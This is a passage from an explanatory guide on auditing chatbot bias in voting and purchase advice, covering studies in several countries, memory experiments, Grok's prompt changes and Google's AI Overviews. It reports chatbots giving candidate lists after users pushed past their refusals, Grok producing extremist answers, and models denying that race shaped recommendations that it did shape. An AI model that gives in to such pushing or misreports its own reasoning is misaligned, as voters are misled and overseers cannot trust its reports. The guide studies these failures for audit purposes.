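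Expected seats are the wrong standard here, because the chatbots' task was to match views. The gap would look smaller by that standard, since forecasts had these two parties winning the most seats. The 56% is not an estimate of the share of Dutch voters who would get this advice, because real voters are not spread evenly across parties. To estimate that share, the auditor would have to weight each profile by how many voters hold similar views.

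The press release also states that the two parties came up "regardless of the user's question or command", which seems too strong. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that right-wing preferences tended to lead to PVV (30%) and left-wing ones to GroenLinks-PvdA (25%). The chatbots apparently recognised which side a voter was on but often failed to distinguish between the parties on that side.

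The comparison with voting aids may be less independent than it looks. According to Firstpost's *Don’t let AI chatbots tell you how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns*, the authority based its profiles on validated Dutch voting aids. If a profile repeats a party's own answers to StemWijzer, StemWijzer will match it to that party almost automatically. The test still shows that chatbots often fail at a task with a known answer, which is a good reason not to rely on them for it, but it does not measure how well a chatbot or a voting aid would serve someone with mixed views.

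Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens attributed the skew to the way chatbots work, including their use of unverifiable training data and web pages that may be wrong or outdated. Its project manager, Joost van der Burgt, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a chatbot may pick what "seems like a safe choice" for one end of the spectrum and may confuse parties with similar views. Comparing chatbots with voting aids cannot show which of these causes are responsible. The chatbots also recommended JA21, a fairly young party with less media coverage, surprisingly often, which does not fit the safe-choice explanation well.

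### When voters ask in their own words

In a University of Amsterdam survey of more than 1,000 Dutch citizens (2025), one in ten said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice. Probably few of them would enter a complete list of policy positions.

In September 2025, 47 employees of the Dutch radio station BNR asked four chatbots a much vaguer question. They asked which party to vote for if they wanted the Netherlands to do well, and told the chatbots to name only one. IO+'s *AI knows who you should vote for* reports that ChatGPT named D66 in three quarters of cases, while Grok usually named VVD. Gemini's answers varied, partly with the chat history, and Copilot declined to choose. Both D66 and VVD had come first relatively rarely in the authority's test. One wording tried in one office can't establish a default answer, but the contrast suggests that results for detailed profiles don't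 reliably predict the answers to a vague question.

XYZ's *When chatbots become political advisers* describes a Spanish study that asked chatbots more than 1,200 questions based on concerns from opinion surveys, such as who to vote for if you are worried about unemployment. The chatbots recommended the governing PSOE most often. They mentioned the conservative Partido Popular in the most answers, but explicitly recommended it in fewer than 30% of cases. Questions based on concerns are closer to ordinary use than a list of positions, but they have no right answer, because someone worried about unemployment could reasonably vote for almost any party.

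An auditor could combine the two approaches by asking volunteers to complete a voting aid and then ask a chatbot for advice in their own words. Each volunteer's result from the aid would be the standard for judging the chatbot's advice to them.

### Votes, experts and voting aids can disagree

Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, calculated a best match for 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election. In a survey, these people had placed themselves on scales from 1 to 11 for taxes, immigration and climate policy, and had rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5. The researchers gave this information to Gemini 3 Flash and asked it to recommend a party. For comparison, an "expert model" chose the party with the smallest distance from the voter, using party positions estimated by political scientists:

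distance = sum over the issues of importance × |voter's position − party's position|

Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of these voters. The expert model recommended it to about 19%, and 15% reported having voted for it. Gemini's rate was therefore about 1.5 times the expert model's and nearly twice the reported vote share. The second comparison also depends on the source of the vote share, since the AfD won 20.8% in the election itself. Atkinson and Saproza note that some respondents may have been reluctant to admit voting for it.

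The standard also affects whether Gemini's advice looks helpful. If the voters had followed it instead of voting as they did, just over half would have chosen a party closer to their views, and about 12% one further away. Compared with the expert model, Gemini made a worse choice for 32%. In most of these errors, as in the Dutch test, Gemini recommended a party on the same side of politics as the better match. For example, the extra AfD recommendations went mainly to people whom the expert model had matched with the CDU/CSU or the FDP.

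However, the researchers used the expert positions both to choose the best party and to measure closeness, so nothing could score better than the expert model. Voters may also have had good reasons for their choice that were unrelated to the three issues.

Voting aids depend on similar design choices. In an invented example, a voter's positions are 9 on immigration and 4 on taxes, with importance weights of 5 and 1. Party A is at 10 on immigration and 7 on taxes, while Party B is at 7 on immigration and 4 on taxes. Multiplying each gap by its weight gives a distance of 5 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 8 for Party A and 5 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 10 for Party B, so Party A is the better match. Without the weights, the distances are 4 and 2, and Party B is the better match.

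*The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes research on the Swiss voting aid Smartvote in which seemingly small choices about questions, weights and distance measures substantially changed the recommendations. An audit that uses two voting aids should therefore report how often they agree. The Dutch government has not endorsed a standard. In the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2026), the interior minister explained that the government had so far stayed out of voting aids to remain neutral, but was considering whether it should help safeguard their reliability.

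### Later tests in other countries

Several later tests also found that chatbots favour a few parties, though not always the most popular ones. Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026) includes details that the Dutch press release lacks. In March 2026, the civil liberties group entered Hungarian parties' positions into the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, using clean browser sessions and a Hungarian connection. When the group entered the views of the governing party, Fidesz, and asked for voting advice, Gemini identified Fidesz in all ten runs and ChatGPT did so in five. When it entered the views of the main challenger, Tisza, Gemini identified Tisza once and ChatGPT never did.

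Simon points out in *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?* that Tisza went on to win a two-thirds majority, so a preference for popular parties is an unlikely explanation. Many answers discussed parties that were not running, which suggests that outdated information was part of the problem. But each figure is based on ten runs of one prompt, and a different summary of Tisza's positions might have produced better matches.

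University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports a Danish test in which researchers built fictitious voters from election candidates' questionnaire answers. The chatbots recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often, while some models never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first. Candidates sometimes disagree with their own party, so a candidate's party is not necessarily the best match for their answers.

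A much larger Japanese experiment shows that the political lean an auditor finds can depend on whether the prompts include political views. According to the Shorenstein Asia-Pacific Research Center's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, Andrew Hall and Sho Miyazaki created 36,300 voter profiles and tested five models with web search during the February 2026 election. When the profiles contained left-leaning views, all five models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party, even though other parties held broadly similar positions. When the profiles contained no policy views, three of the five recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party at high rates.

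Hall and Miyazaki traced the Communist recommendations to the models' sources. The party's newspaper is free to read online, while major Japanese news sites block AI companies' software from collecting their articles.

### Comparing a platform with itself

Auditors can avoid some disputes about outside standards by comparing two answers from the same system. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash passages based on parties' official explanations of their positions in two voting aids, the German Wahl-O-Mat and the Dutch StemWijzer, and asked them to describe a party's position on an issue. In the German test, the models averaged 97% for accuracy, impartiality and suitable caution when the passage was clear, but 80% when the passages contradicted each other.

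The researchers also replaced the parties' names with labels such as "Party A". A model that relies only on the passage should describe the same position equally well under either name. But the failures shifted with the labels, which suggests that the models also used their existing associations with the parties. Researchers can make this comparison without deciding which party deserves more recommendations.

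*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared AI Overviews with Featured Snippets, which are passages that Google extracts from web pages and sometimes shows on the same results page. In April 2025, the researchers sent Google 1,508 questions about baby care and pregnancy from a New York address without logging in. Both kinds of answer appeared for 322 questions, and human coders judged 32% of these pairs inconsistent. The figure was 41% for readers who look only at the highlighted text.

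Direct contradictions, such as "safe" and "unsafe", made up 1.8% of the full pairs. Another 18.7% had mismatched numbers, and 11.8% had other conflicts, such as different conditions or one answer missing the point of the question. The coders' agreement on consistency was 0.74, where 1 is perfect, so some of the pairs were open to interpretation. The comparison identifies answers that might confuse a parent, but it can't show which answer is wrong, and two consistent answers could both be wrong.

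Some of the study's other measures still need an outside standard. For example, only 11% of AI Overviews and 7% of Featured Snippets included advice to consult a health professional. Hu and colleagues find this concerning but acknowledge that there is no established standard for which questions need such advice. A question about when babies start to smile may not need it.

The standard is much clearer for questions that differ only in tone. The researchers took 157 yes-or-no questions, such as whether infants can have juice, and wrote versions of each, some asking whether it was safe and others whether it was unsafe. The facts are the same in every version, so the tone of the answer should not follow that of the question. For the 118 questions where all versions produced an AI Overview, they found no evidence that it did.

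### When answers should differ between users

The answer about juice may depend on the baby's age, but it should not depend on whether a parent writes "safe" or "unsafe". A difference between two users' recommendations is *personalisation* if the trait that separates them bears on the right answer, and *bias* if it does not. In the Japanese experiment, policy views changed the models' party recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, which is personalisation. Demographic details changed them by 0.5 to 7 points, which looks like bias, because it is hard to see why someone's gender should matter once the model knows their policy views.

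Race is harder to handle in advice about where to study or live. A Black student may want to attend a historically Black university, or may want recommendations that ignore race. For *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024), Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues sent about 120,000 requests for university or neighbourhood recommendations to seven models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The requests came from simulated Asian, Black, Hispanic and White users. Some users stated their race, as in "keep in mind, I am Black". Others wrote in a dialect or mentioned something associated with a racial group, such as volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities.

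For every list of recommendations, the researchers looked up the share of students or residents in each recommended place who belonged to the user's racial group, then averaged those shares. They treated an explicit statement of race as an invitation to personalise, but not the other cues. The models responded most to stated race, less to associated references, and hardly at all to dialect.

The associated references don't test for bias cleanly, because a mention of volunteering also reveals a person's interests. The researchers compiled them from lists the models had produced for each group, so they are probably more stereotypical than what real users mention. The reasons the models gave for their recommendations are better evidence. When users had similar test scores and the same concern about cost, and differed only in dialect, the answers emphasized lenient admissions more for Hispanic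 users and part-time work more for Black users.

The models were also unreliable when asked whether race had influenced their recommendations. These are GPT-4o's results for simulated Black users:

| Prompt and later reply | Average Black share at universities | Average Black share in neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|
| No identity cue | 9.4% | 12.5% |
| Identity cue, model denied that race mattered | 11.1% | 15.9% |
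| Identity cue, model acknowledged that race mattered | 28.3% | 35.6% |

When GPT-4o's responses denied using race, its recommendations still differed a little from those without a cue. But for GPT-4o mini's university recommendations to Black users, the averages were nearly the same, at 11.18% after a denial and 11.17% without a cue. An auditor should therefore measure the effect of a trait instead of asking the chatbot about it.

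Personalisation can also go wrong when a user invites it. When users said they were Black, both Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro took race into account in their recommendations. But the neighbourhoods Llama recommended were home to just 7.8% of the Black population of New York, Los Angeles and Chicago, compared with over 50% for Gemini.

The answer without a cue isn't necessarily neutral. In the same study, the universities that GPT-4o recommended were 77.6% White on average without a cue and 79.0% White for White users. Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that the default already suits White users, while others have to reveal more about themselves to get recommendations that fit. The change could be small partly because the White share was already high and had little room to rise. To judge the default, the auditor would need an outside standard, such as the make-up of all the universities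 likely to admit the student.

In the laptop audit, a chatbot may guess what someone needs from the fact that they are retired, even though retirement does not determine which laptop suits them. The auditor can test this by adding the same needs, such as a large screen and long battery life, to the student's and the pensioner's prompts. If the gap between the groups disappears, the chatbot was probably guessing their needs from the identity cue, and data on what real students and pensioners want can show whether those guesses were accurate. If the gap remains, the chatbot is giving different recommendations to people with the same stated needs, which is harder to defend. The same test would help explain the persona effect that Jack and colleagues measured, since a small business in London and a finance manager in Germany may well need different software.

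The auditor should settle which differences would count as bias in advance, along with the prompts and the main outcome.

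## From a pattern in the answers to a claim about platform policy

Suppose the laptop auditor gives students and pensioners the same stated needs, and the chatbot still recommends Alder more often to students. The auditor can now defend calling this a bias. Saying that the company steers students towards Alder is a much stronger claim, because it implies that somebody decided to do so, which the auditor cannot establish from the answers alone. The table lists four claims that audit reports often conflate, ordered from easiest to hardest to establish.

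| Claim | Laptop example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | These prompts drew these answers in October | A complete log of prompts, settings and answers |
| Pattern | Students get Alder more often, however they ask | Many wordings, cues and accounts, with a margin of error |
| Cause | The gap comes from the web search | A test that changes the search results and nothing else |
| Choice | The company decided to promote Alder to students | Instructions, contracts, statements or dated changes that reveal intent |

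A test from the weeks before the November 2026 US midterm elections illustrates the difference. The design studio Convovo asked two models, Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, whom to vote for in nearly 500 races, and told them to name one candidate and not to hedge. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch article, Grok picked the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT picked the Democrat in 97%. GPT picked the Democrat even in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts.

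The pattern is clear and holds across many races. But Convovo used only one wording, and OpenAI objected that the test went through a developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The cause is also uncertain. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative group, in 23%. Grok may have picked Republicans because its sources did. But a model usually writes its own search queries, so the choice of sources may come from the model or its instructions. The test does not show that either company chose a party.

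### Patterns that nobody chose

At least four other explanations compete with a deliberate choice:

- *Training data.* The model may have learned from thousands of reviews to associate Alder with college, without anyone at the company noticing.
- *Search results.* The pages that are easiest to find or read may favour one option. Hall and Miyazaki blamed this for the Japanese Communist Party's success with chatbots.
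- *Silent updates.* If the provider changes the model halfway through an audit, and most of the student prompts ran before the change, the update will look like an effect of being a student.
- *The auditor's cue.* "I'm a first-year student" may suggest a small budget or a heavy backpack, and the model may be answering that.

Providers choose their training data and search tools, but a company can choose a search tool without knowing which laptops it will favour. Even proof that the search causes the gap therefore does not show that the company intended the gap.

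### Changing one layer at a time

To find the cause, an auditor has to change one layer of the system while keeping the others fixed. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) presents TRACE, a program that does this. It runs a language model inside Pi, an open-source *harness* (software that supplies a model with instructions, memories and tools). The researcher writes a baseline configuration and a set of conditions that each replace one part of it. TRACE repeats every condition, starts each run in a fresh workspace and logs everything it sends to the model.

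Hagar used TRACE to test whether a memory about the user changes the sources a model cites. The model was asked five questions about the midterms, such as whether fraud was likely to play a role and which party would win the Senate. For each question, the search tool always returned the same ten articles. Three came from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist publishers and three from right-leaning publishers, as rated by the company AllSides. The tenth advanced a false claim or conspiracy theory.

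The ten conditions differed only in the memory. One had none, and the other nine each had a short text. Two texts identified the user as a Republican or a Democrat, and two gave an occupation whose members tend to support one party. Three named a publisher the user likes to read, one expressed distrust of the media, and one, as a placebo, mentioned a houseplant on the user's desk. Three OpenAI models and three Anthropic models answered each question ten times per condition, for 3,000 trials in total. Hagar shuffled the order of the articles but compared each answer with one the same model gave without a memory, for the same question and article order.

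Hagar measured partisan balance by taking the first three sources an answer cited, subtracting the number of left-leaning sources from the number of right-leaning ones, and dividing by the number of sources counted. An answer that cites one right-leaning and two left-leaning sources scores (1 − 2) / 3, or −0.33.

| Memory | Outcome | Average change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Likes a left-leaning publisher | Publisher among first three sources | +33.0 points (28.7 to 37.7) |
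| Likes a centrist publisher | Publisher among first three sources | +32.7 points (28.0 to 37.3) |
| Likes a right-leaning publisher | Publisher among first three sources | +39.0 points (34.3 to 43.7) |
| Is a Republican | Partisan balance | +0.125 (0.081 to 0.166) |
| Is a Democrat | Partisan balance | −0.035 (−0.072 to 0.002) |
| Distrusts the media | Partisan balance | +0.123 (0.085 to 0.161) |
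| Distrusts the media | Misinformation article cited anywhere | +6.3 points (2.7 to 10.0) |

The publisher memories had by far the largest effect. GPT-6 Luna cited the preferred right-leaning publisher among its first three sources in 58% of answers, up from 8% without a memory. The Claude models already cited about seven of the ten articles, so the preferred publisher mostly moved up the list. The Republican memory had a smaller effect, equivalent to replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about one answer in five. The occupation memories had no significant effect, and neither did the houseplant memory, so the mere presence of a memory does not explain the results.

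The 6.3-point rise in misinformation citations is an average across six models with very different results. Claude Opus 5.5 cited the misleading article in 54% of answers with the distrust memory and 24% without one. Claude Fable 5.1's rate rose from 6% to 20%, which was not statistically significant, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's fell from 26% to 20%. The three OpenAI models never cited the article. Without Opus, the average increase would be 1.6 points. The increase therefore came from this memory combined with a particular model, not from the memory alone.

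Besides distrust of the media, the memory included a second sentence that described the user as developing a theory about problems with the integrity of the election. A model might cite a conspiracy article because it seems relevant to that theory, or to warn the user about it. Hagar notes that a citation is not necessarily an endorsement. Testing each sentence separately would show whether distrust of the media is enough to produce these citations.

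Without a memory, all six models leaned left in their first three citations, with scores from −0.10 to −0.36. The search tool cannot have caused this by returning more left-leaning publishers, because its fixed results included equal numbers from the left and right. The models may prefer left-leaning publishers, or the left-leaning articles may have answered the questions better. For three of the five questions, Hagar had to search elsewhere to find enough right-leaning articles, and these may have fit the questions less well.

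The laptop auditor could do the same by giving the model ten fixed reviews that treat all the brands equally well. If students still get Alder more often, the search results are not the whole explanation. Swapping the brand names in the reviews would then show whether the model responds to the name or to the laptop described.

### What an open test environment leaves out

TRACE gives the auditor control by replacing the commercial product with a much simpler system. The experiment used Hagar's own short system prompt and two tools, and Hagar warns that the findings may not replicate in commercial products. In the Stanford comparison, copying an app's system prompt into the API did not reliably reproduce the app's answers, so a harness with a different prompt is likely to match them even less closely.

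The effect TRACE measured could be larger or smaller than the effect of memory in a real product. TRACE put a single blunt sentence directly before the question, whereas a real memory contains many facts that may be irrelevant to the question, so TRACE probably exaggerates the effect. But its search tool returned the same articles whatever the model typed, while in a real product a memory could also change the search query and bring up different pages.

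*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) is a field audit that isolates the effect of memory in ChatGPT itself. It reports preliminary results from 160 users in five US states with competitive Senate races. From 31 October to 3 November, a browser extension sent political questions through the participants' own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two language models then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), with the memory setting withheld.

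Answers from different memory settings differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than answers from the same setting, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Turning memory on moved answers towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. So memory affects political answers in the real product only slightly on average, but individual answers can change much more. For example, a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off, but with memory on got one rated −3 that recommended the Democratic candidate.

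Unlike Hagar, the Algorithms+Elections Project found no substantial differences in the sources cited. This may be because real memories contain few remarks as direct as "the user identifies as a Republican", or because a study of 160 people can miss a small shift. Even with memory turned off, ChatGPT often has access to a user's name and approximate location. The comparison therefore measures the effect of memory, not of personalisation as a whole.

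An auditor can combine the two methods, using TRACE to show that a one-sentence memory is enough to change which sources a model cites, and the field audit to show how much memory matters in practice. Neither shows that a company wanted partisan answers. OpenAI chose to build a memory that adapts answers to the user, and the political slant may be a side effect.

### Before and after a documented change

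When a provider documents a change to its own product, auditors can test its effect. The best-known example is Grok, developed by xAI (now called SpaceXAI). In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that on 14 May 2025 someone had changed the prompt of Grok's X account without authorisation, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then began making claims about violence against white people in South Africa. After the incident, xAI started publishing its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where SpaceXAI still maintains a public collection.

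In early July, xAI changed the instructions again. Fortune (2025) reported that the new prompt told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect views that were well supported.

The simplest test, asking Grok the same questions before and after the change, could not isolate the effect of the change because xAI also launched a new model, Grok 4, that week. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a better design. New York Times reporters sent 41 political questions to Grok's API with the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. They also tested a business version without these editorial instructions. If the model behind the API stayed the same throughout, consistent differences must come from the prompts.

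One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics when given the 16 May prompt, but named the left when given the 6 July prompt. By 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right and about a third had moved to the left, according to a Times passage quoted in FlowingData (2025). The business version gave much more neutral answers.

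This is good evidence that the system prompt caused the rightward shift. The evidence that somebody intended the shift comes from outside the test. WUSF (2025) reports that when a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Elon Musk, who owns the company, promised to "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was "low fertility rates", an issue Musk is known for raising. A stated aim followed by a matching change is much stronger evidence of intent than the new answer alone. The American Airlines president's testimony about SABRE was the same kind of evidence.

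The Decoder concludes that Grok's political slant results from deliberate editorial choices. That is convincing for the instructions and the general direction of the change, but not for every answer, because an instruction can have effects the company did not intend. Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke", so he presumably did not want a third of the answers to move left. After xAI instructed Grok to be politically incorrect, Grok also praised Adolf Hitler, for which xAI apologised.

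Finding an instruction in the prompt also doesn't prove that it was company policy. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI blamed unauthorised edits for both the May incident and an earlier one in February. Outsiders can't easily check such a claim, though the company is still responsible for who can edit its prompts.

Published prompts may also be incomplete. Willison (2025), a programmer who follows these changes, quotes xAI's explanation of the July incidents and points out in a separate post that xAI blamed the antisemitic answers partly on a sentence missing from the published history of its prompts. An auditor who tested only the published versions would not have tested that sentence.

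Conversely, a pattern can look like the result of an instruction that was never given. The Daily Herald reported that shortly after Grok 4 launched, it responded to a question about the conflict in the Middle East by searching X for Musk's opinions. According to xAI, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions, but that as xAI's product it should see what the company or Musk had said. xAI then added an instruction for Grok to rely on independent analysis. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI did not consider the old behaviour right for a truth-seeking AI.

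If that account is correct, the only deliberate decision about the behaviour was to stop it. xAI had an interest in this explanation, but an auditor could test it by asking the same questions through the API with prompts that attribute the model to different companies. If the model looked up the opinions of whichever company the prompt named, xAI's account would be more credible.

### Changes without an announcement

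Many changes have no published date, so the auditor has to detect them from the answers. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost every day from July to November and collected more than 16 million responses (Fortune, 2025). Daily measurements can show a sudden shift and narrow down its date, which two rounds of testing months apart cannot do. The auditor can then check whether a candidate withdrew that day or whether only one company's models changed. Even so, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu reports that MIT researchers working on voters' use of AI said it was too early for definitive conclusions about systemic bias.

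States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) describes an unannounced change that spoiled a comparison. The US group wanted to know whether Google's AI Overviews gave different election information to a user with a history of reading sceptical claims about elections. It first collected answers in an ordinary browser session without an account, and these averaged 224.5 words. Around 2 February 2026, Google began replacing many of these answers with a list of links and nine words of text. States United collected all 79 answers for the sceptical user on or after that date, and every one was a list of links.

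Comparing the sceptical user with the earlier answers would have suggested that Google withheld explanations from election sceptics. States United warned that it could not separate the effect of the account from the effect of the new format. Alternating between the two kinds of user within each day would have avoided this problem.

In the study's spot checks on the same days, questions unrelated to elections still received written summaries. This suggests that Google applied a rule to election questions rather than changing the format for everything, although a larger comparison would be more convincing. Summaries also came back on a few later dates, which suggests that Google was still adjusting the system.

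### Asking the chatbot for its reasons

States United asked Google AI why the format had changed. The output listed improving accuracy, reducing false statements and addressing publishers' concerns as aims, and included the claim that the change would help make AI search more profitable. In its report, States United treats this answer as Google's stated rationale and as an acknowledgment that benefiting users was not the company's only motive.

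Google may have had these motives, but the answer is weak evidence of them. A chatbot does not normally have access to its developer's internal discussions. When asked for a reason, it can assemble a plausible one from its training data or from articles by people who were guessing. The question also presupposes that there was a change to explain.

A model's statements about itself can be unreliable. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found a viral joke and called itself "MechaHitler", according to the xAI statement that Willison quotes. Models' explanations of single recommendations are unreliable too, as Kantharuban and colleagues found when they asked models whether a user's race had influenced the answer.

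An auditor can test such explanations with a false premise. In new conversations, the auditor would ask Google AI why it had replaced lists of links with summaries, when it had actually done the reverse. If it explained the invented change just as confidently, its original explanation would be very weak evidence. A statement from a Google spokesperson would be better evidence, because the company would be accountable for it.

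Records of what a system did are also more useful than its explanations. Grok's search record showed that it had looked for Musk's opinions, even before anyone knew why. An auditor who finds such a search can block it and check whether the answer changes.

### Comparing answers with published rules

When a provider has published a rule, the auditor can test whether the product follows it and doesn't need to prove a hidden motive. The auditor should save a dated copy of the rule before testing and check which products it covers, since a rule for the consumer app may not apply to the API.

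Election rules are the easiest to test if they are specific. If a provider states that its chatbot does not recommend candidates, the auditor can count how often it does. Refusals that match the rule are good evidence of policy. Recommendations that break it are evidence of a failure, but they do not show that the company secretly supports the candidates named.

*Political neutrality* is harder to test because the auditor first has to define it. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as "objective by default", and xAI claims to be committed to political neutrality. To test such claims fairly, an auditor could swap the parties in otherwise identical questions and compare the length, tone and caution of the answers. Even if the answers matched, people could still disagree about whether equally long answers are neutral when the evidence favours one side.

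*Advertising rules* require more care. Suppose a provider promises that advertisers cannot influence answers, and the auditor finds that Alder often appears in both the ads and the recommendations. A question about student laptops could trigger both without either affecting the other. A better test is to measure how often the chatbot recommends Alder before and after its ad campaign begins, both in a country where the campaign runs and in one where it does not. If recommendations rise only where the ads run, the auditor has grounds to ask whether the provider broke its promise. The campaign may also have led to new reviews that the chatbot found through search, so the auditor should compare the cited sources as well.

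### Default positions and possible positions

Many disputes about these tests arise because a model can express views that it does not express by default. *PRISM* (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, 2024) separates the positions a model takes by default from those it will take if prompted. The method has a model write an essay about a statement instead of asking for its opinion, and another model rates how far the essay agrees with the statement.

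The researchers used the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, which places people on one scale from economic left to right and another from socially liberal to authoritarian. A model's default is the average position of the essays it wrote without an assigned role. The researchers then gave each model eight roles with strong views, such as right-wing or left-wing authoritarian, and used the spread of the resulting positions to measure how far the model would move. With 21 models, 62 statements and nine conditions, the experiment produced 11,718 essays.

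Most models were economically left-wing and socially liberal by default, but they differed in how much their positions changed when they were assigned a role. GPT-4 adopted a wide range of positions, while Llama 2 stayed close to its default. Gemini 1.0 Pro did not argue for economically right-wing positions even when its role called for them. Two models with the same default can therefore respond very differently to a user who asks for the other side's best arguments.

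Models also refused essay prompts less often than direct questions with fixed options, 1% compared with 13% on average. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi conclude that essays give a more accurate estimate of a model's leaning. That may be true, but the lower refusal rate does not prove it, since a model can write an essay for a position without favouring it. They also used only one essay per statement and role, so the results do not show how much the positions would vary between runs. Fixed options also hid some models' neutrality. GPT-3.5 Turbo was neutral on none of the statements when it had to choose an option and on 29% when it wrote essays.

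The distinction helps reconcile the two midterm studies. When Convovo ordered GPT-6.1 Sol to pick a candidate, it nearly always named the Democrat. When participants in the field audit asked ChatGPT for voting advice from their own accounts, the judges found an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers. These participants' questions often stated a priority, such as the cost of living, but did not forbid hedging. Convovo's result describes what a model does when a prompt rules out its usual caution, rather than the advice ChatGPT users normally get. It may still reveal a real leaning, because GPT could have followed the same order by picking the local favourite.

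### The dispute over the midterm answers

NPR, the US public radio network, tested what happens when a user does not accept a chatbot's refusal. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms* (2026) summarises NPR's report of 2 November. NPR asked Meta AI, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini about races in New York on behalf of three invented voters: a liberal in Brooklyn who cared about abortion rights, an independent in Brooklyn who cared about the cost of living, and a conservative in western New York who opposed gun regulations.

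All five chatbots declined to recommend candidates at first. NPR got around most refusals by telling the chatbots that the user was "in a hurry". Within two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative, but none gave one to the independent. Grok's first reply said that it could not and would not tell the user whom to vote for, but it gave a "simple, quick list" after a follow-up. Tim Chambers of the consulting firm Dewey Square Group, who reviewed the transcripts, called such answers "leaky refusals".

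The test does not show that the chatbots favour a party, since they gave lists to voters on both sides. It also cannot explain why the independent got none, because the three voters differed in ideology, main issue and partly in where they lived. Opposition to gun regulations points to one party more clearly than worry about prices does, so the chatbots may have responded to the issue rather than the ideological label. Testing each kind of voter with the same three issues would separate the effect of the issue from that of the label.

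NPR also reported on a study in which Dewey Square Group, working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, asked seven chatbots about voting procedures. It found that 13.9% of the answers were outdated or wrong, and that 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

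OpenAI objected that NPR's experiment "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response" and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic objected that part of the nonprofit's research had used the API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, and that Claude had framed the two lists it gave NPR as responses to the user's own criteria. Anthropic also said that in a sample from late September, requests for advice on whom or what to vote for appeared in only about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude.

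The API objection applies to the study of voting procedures, not to the candidate lists. It is reasonable, but the nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar. Anthropic's point about criteria is stronger. If a voter asks for candidates who oppose gun regulations, a list of them may be closer to a search result than to an endorsement. Whether such a list breaks a rule depends on the rule's wording.

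The 0.01% figure measures how rare such requests are, not how well Claude handles them. In a hypothetical week with 50 million conversations, 0.01% would be 5,000 requests. The sample also ended more than a month before the election, and such requests may have become more common as voting approached.

### What providers are responsible for

OpenAI's objection is an example of a broader argument that an answer which depends on a particular wording is weak evidence of a company's policy. Musk made a similar point after the July 2025 incidents, when he called Grok "too compliant to user prompts", as PolitiFact reported. The opposing view is that providers are responsible for what their products do in response to ordinary requests. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told NPR that if there is a rule against recommending candidates, "it has to work every time".

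OpenAI is right about intent. If a chatbot declines by default and gives in only after several prompts, its answer is poor evidence that the company wanted to give voting advice. But a provider can be responsible for behavior it did not intend, as a car maker can be for brakes that fail. Training and instructions largely determine how easily a chatbot gives in, and users have no control over either.

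The outcome therefore depends largely on how ordinary the wording is. The synonym attack by Lin and colleagues searched thousands of combinations for one that worked, and few users would type the result. Anyone can tell a chatbot they are in a hurry, and people may well do so on the eve of an election. Convovo's instruction not to hedge falls somewhere in between. An auditor can test this by showing volunteers a refusal and recording what they type next. If one in five keeps asking and the chatbot then gives a list half the time, about a tenth of the people who ask for advice will get one.

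Ahmed's standard is too strict to verify. If an auditor sends *n* independent prompts and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Even if a platform refused all 300 of 300 prompts, its failure rate could still be 1%. A regulator could instead set a maximum failure rate for ordinary wordings, and a lower one for errors that might make someone lose their vote.

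Responsibility also grows once the provider knows about a problem. Anthropic told NPR that it had recently updated Claude's default instructions to improve its responses to requests for voting advice, and Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. If a provider can change a behaviour by editing the model's instructions but doesn't do so after a clear report, the behaviour starts to look like a choice, even if it began by accident.

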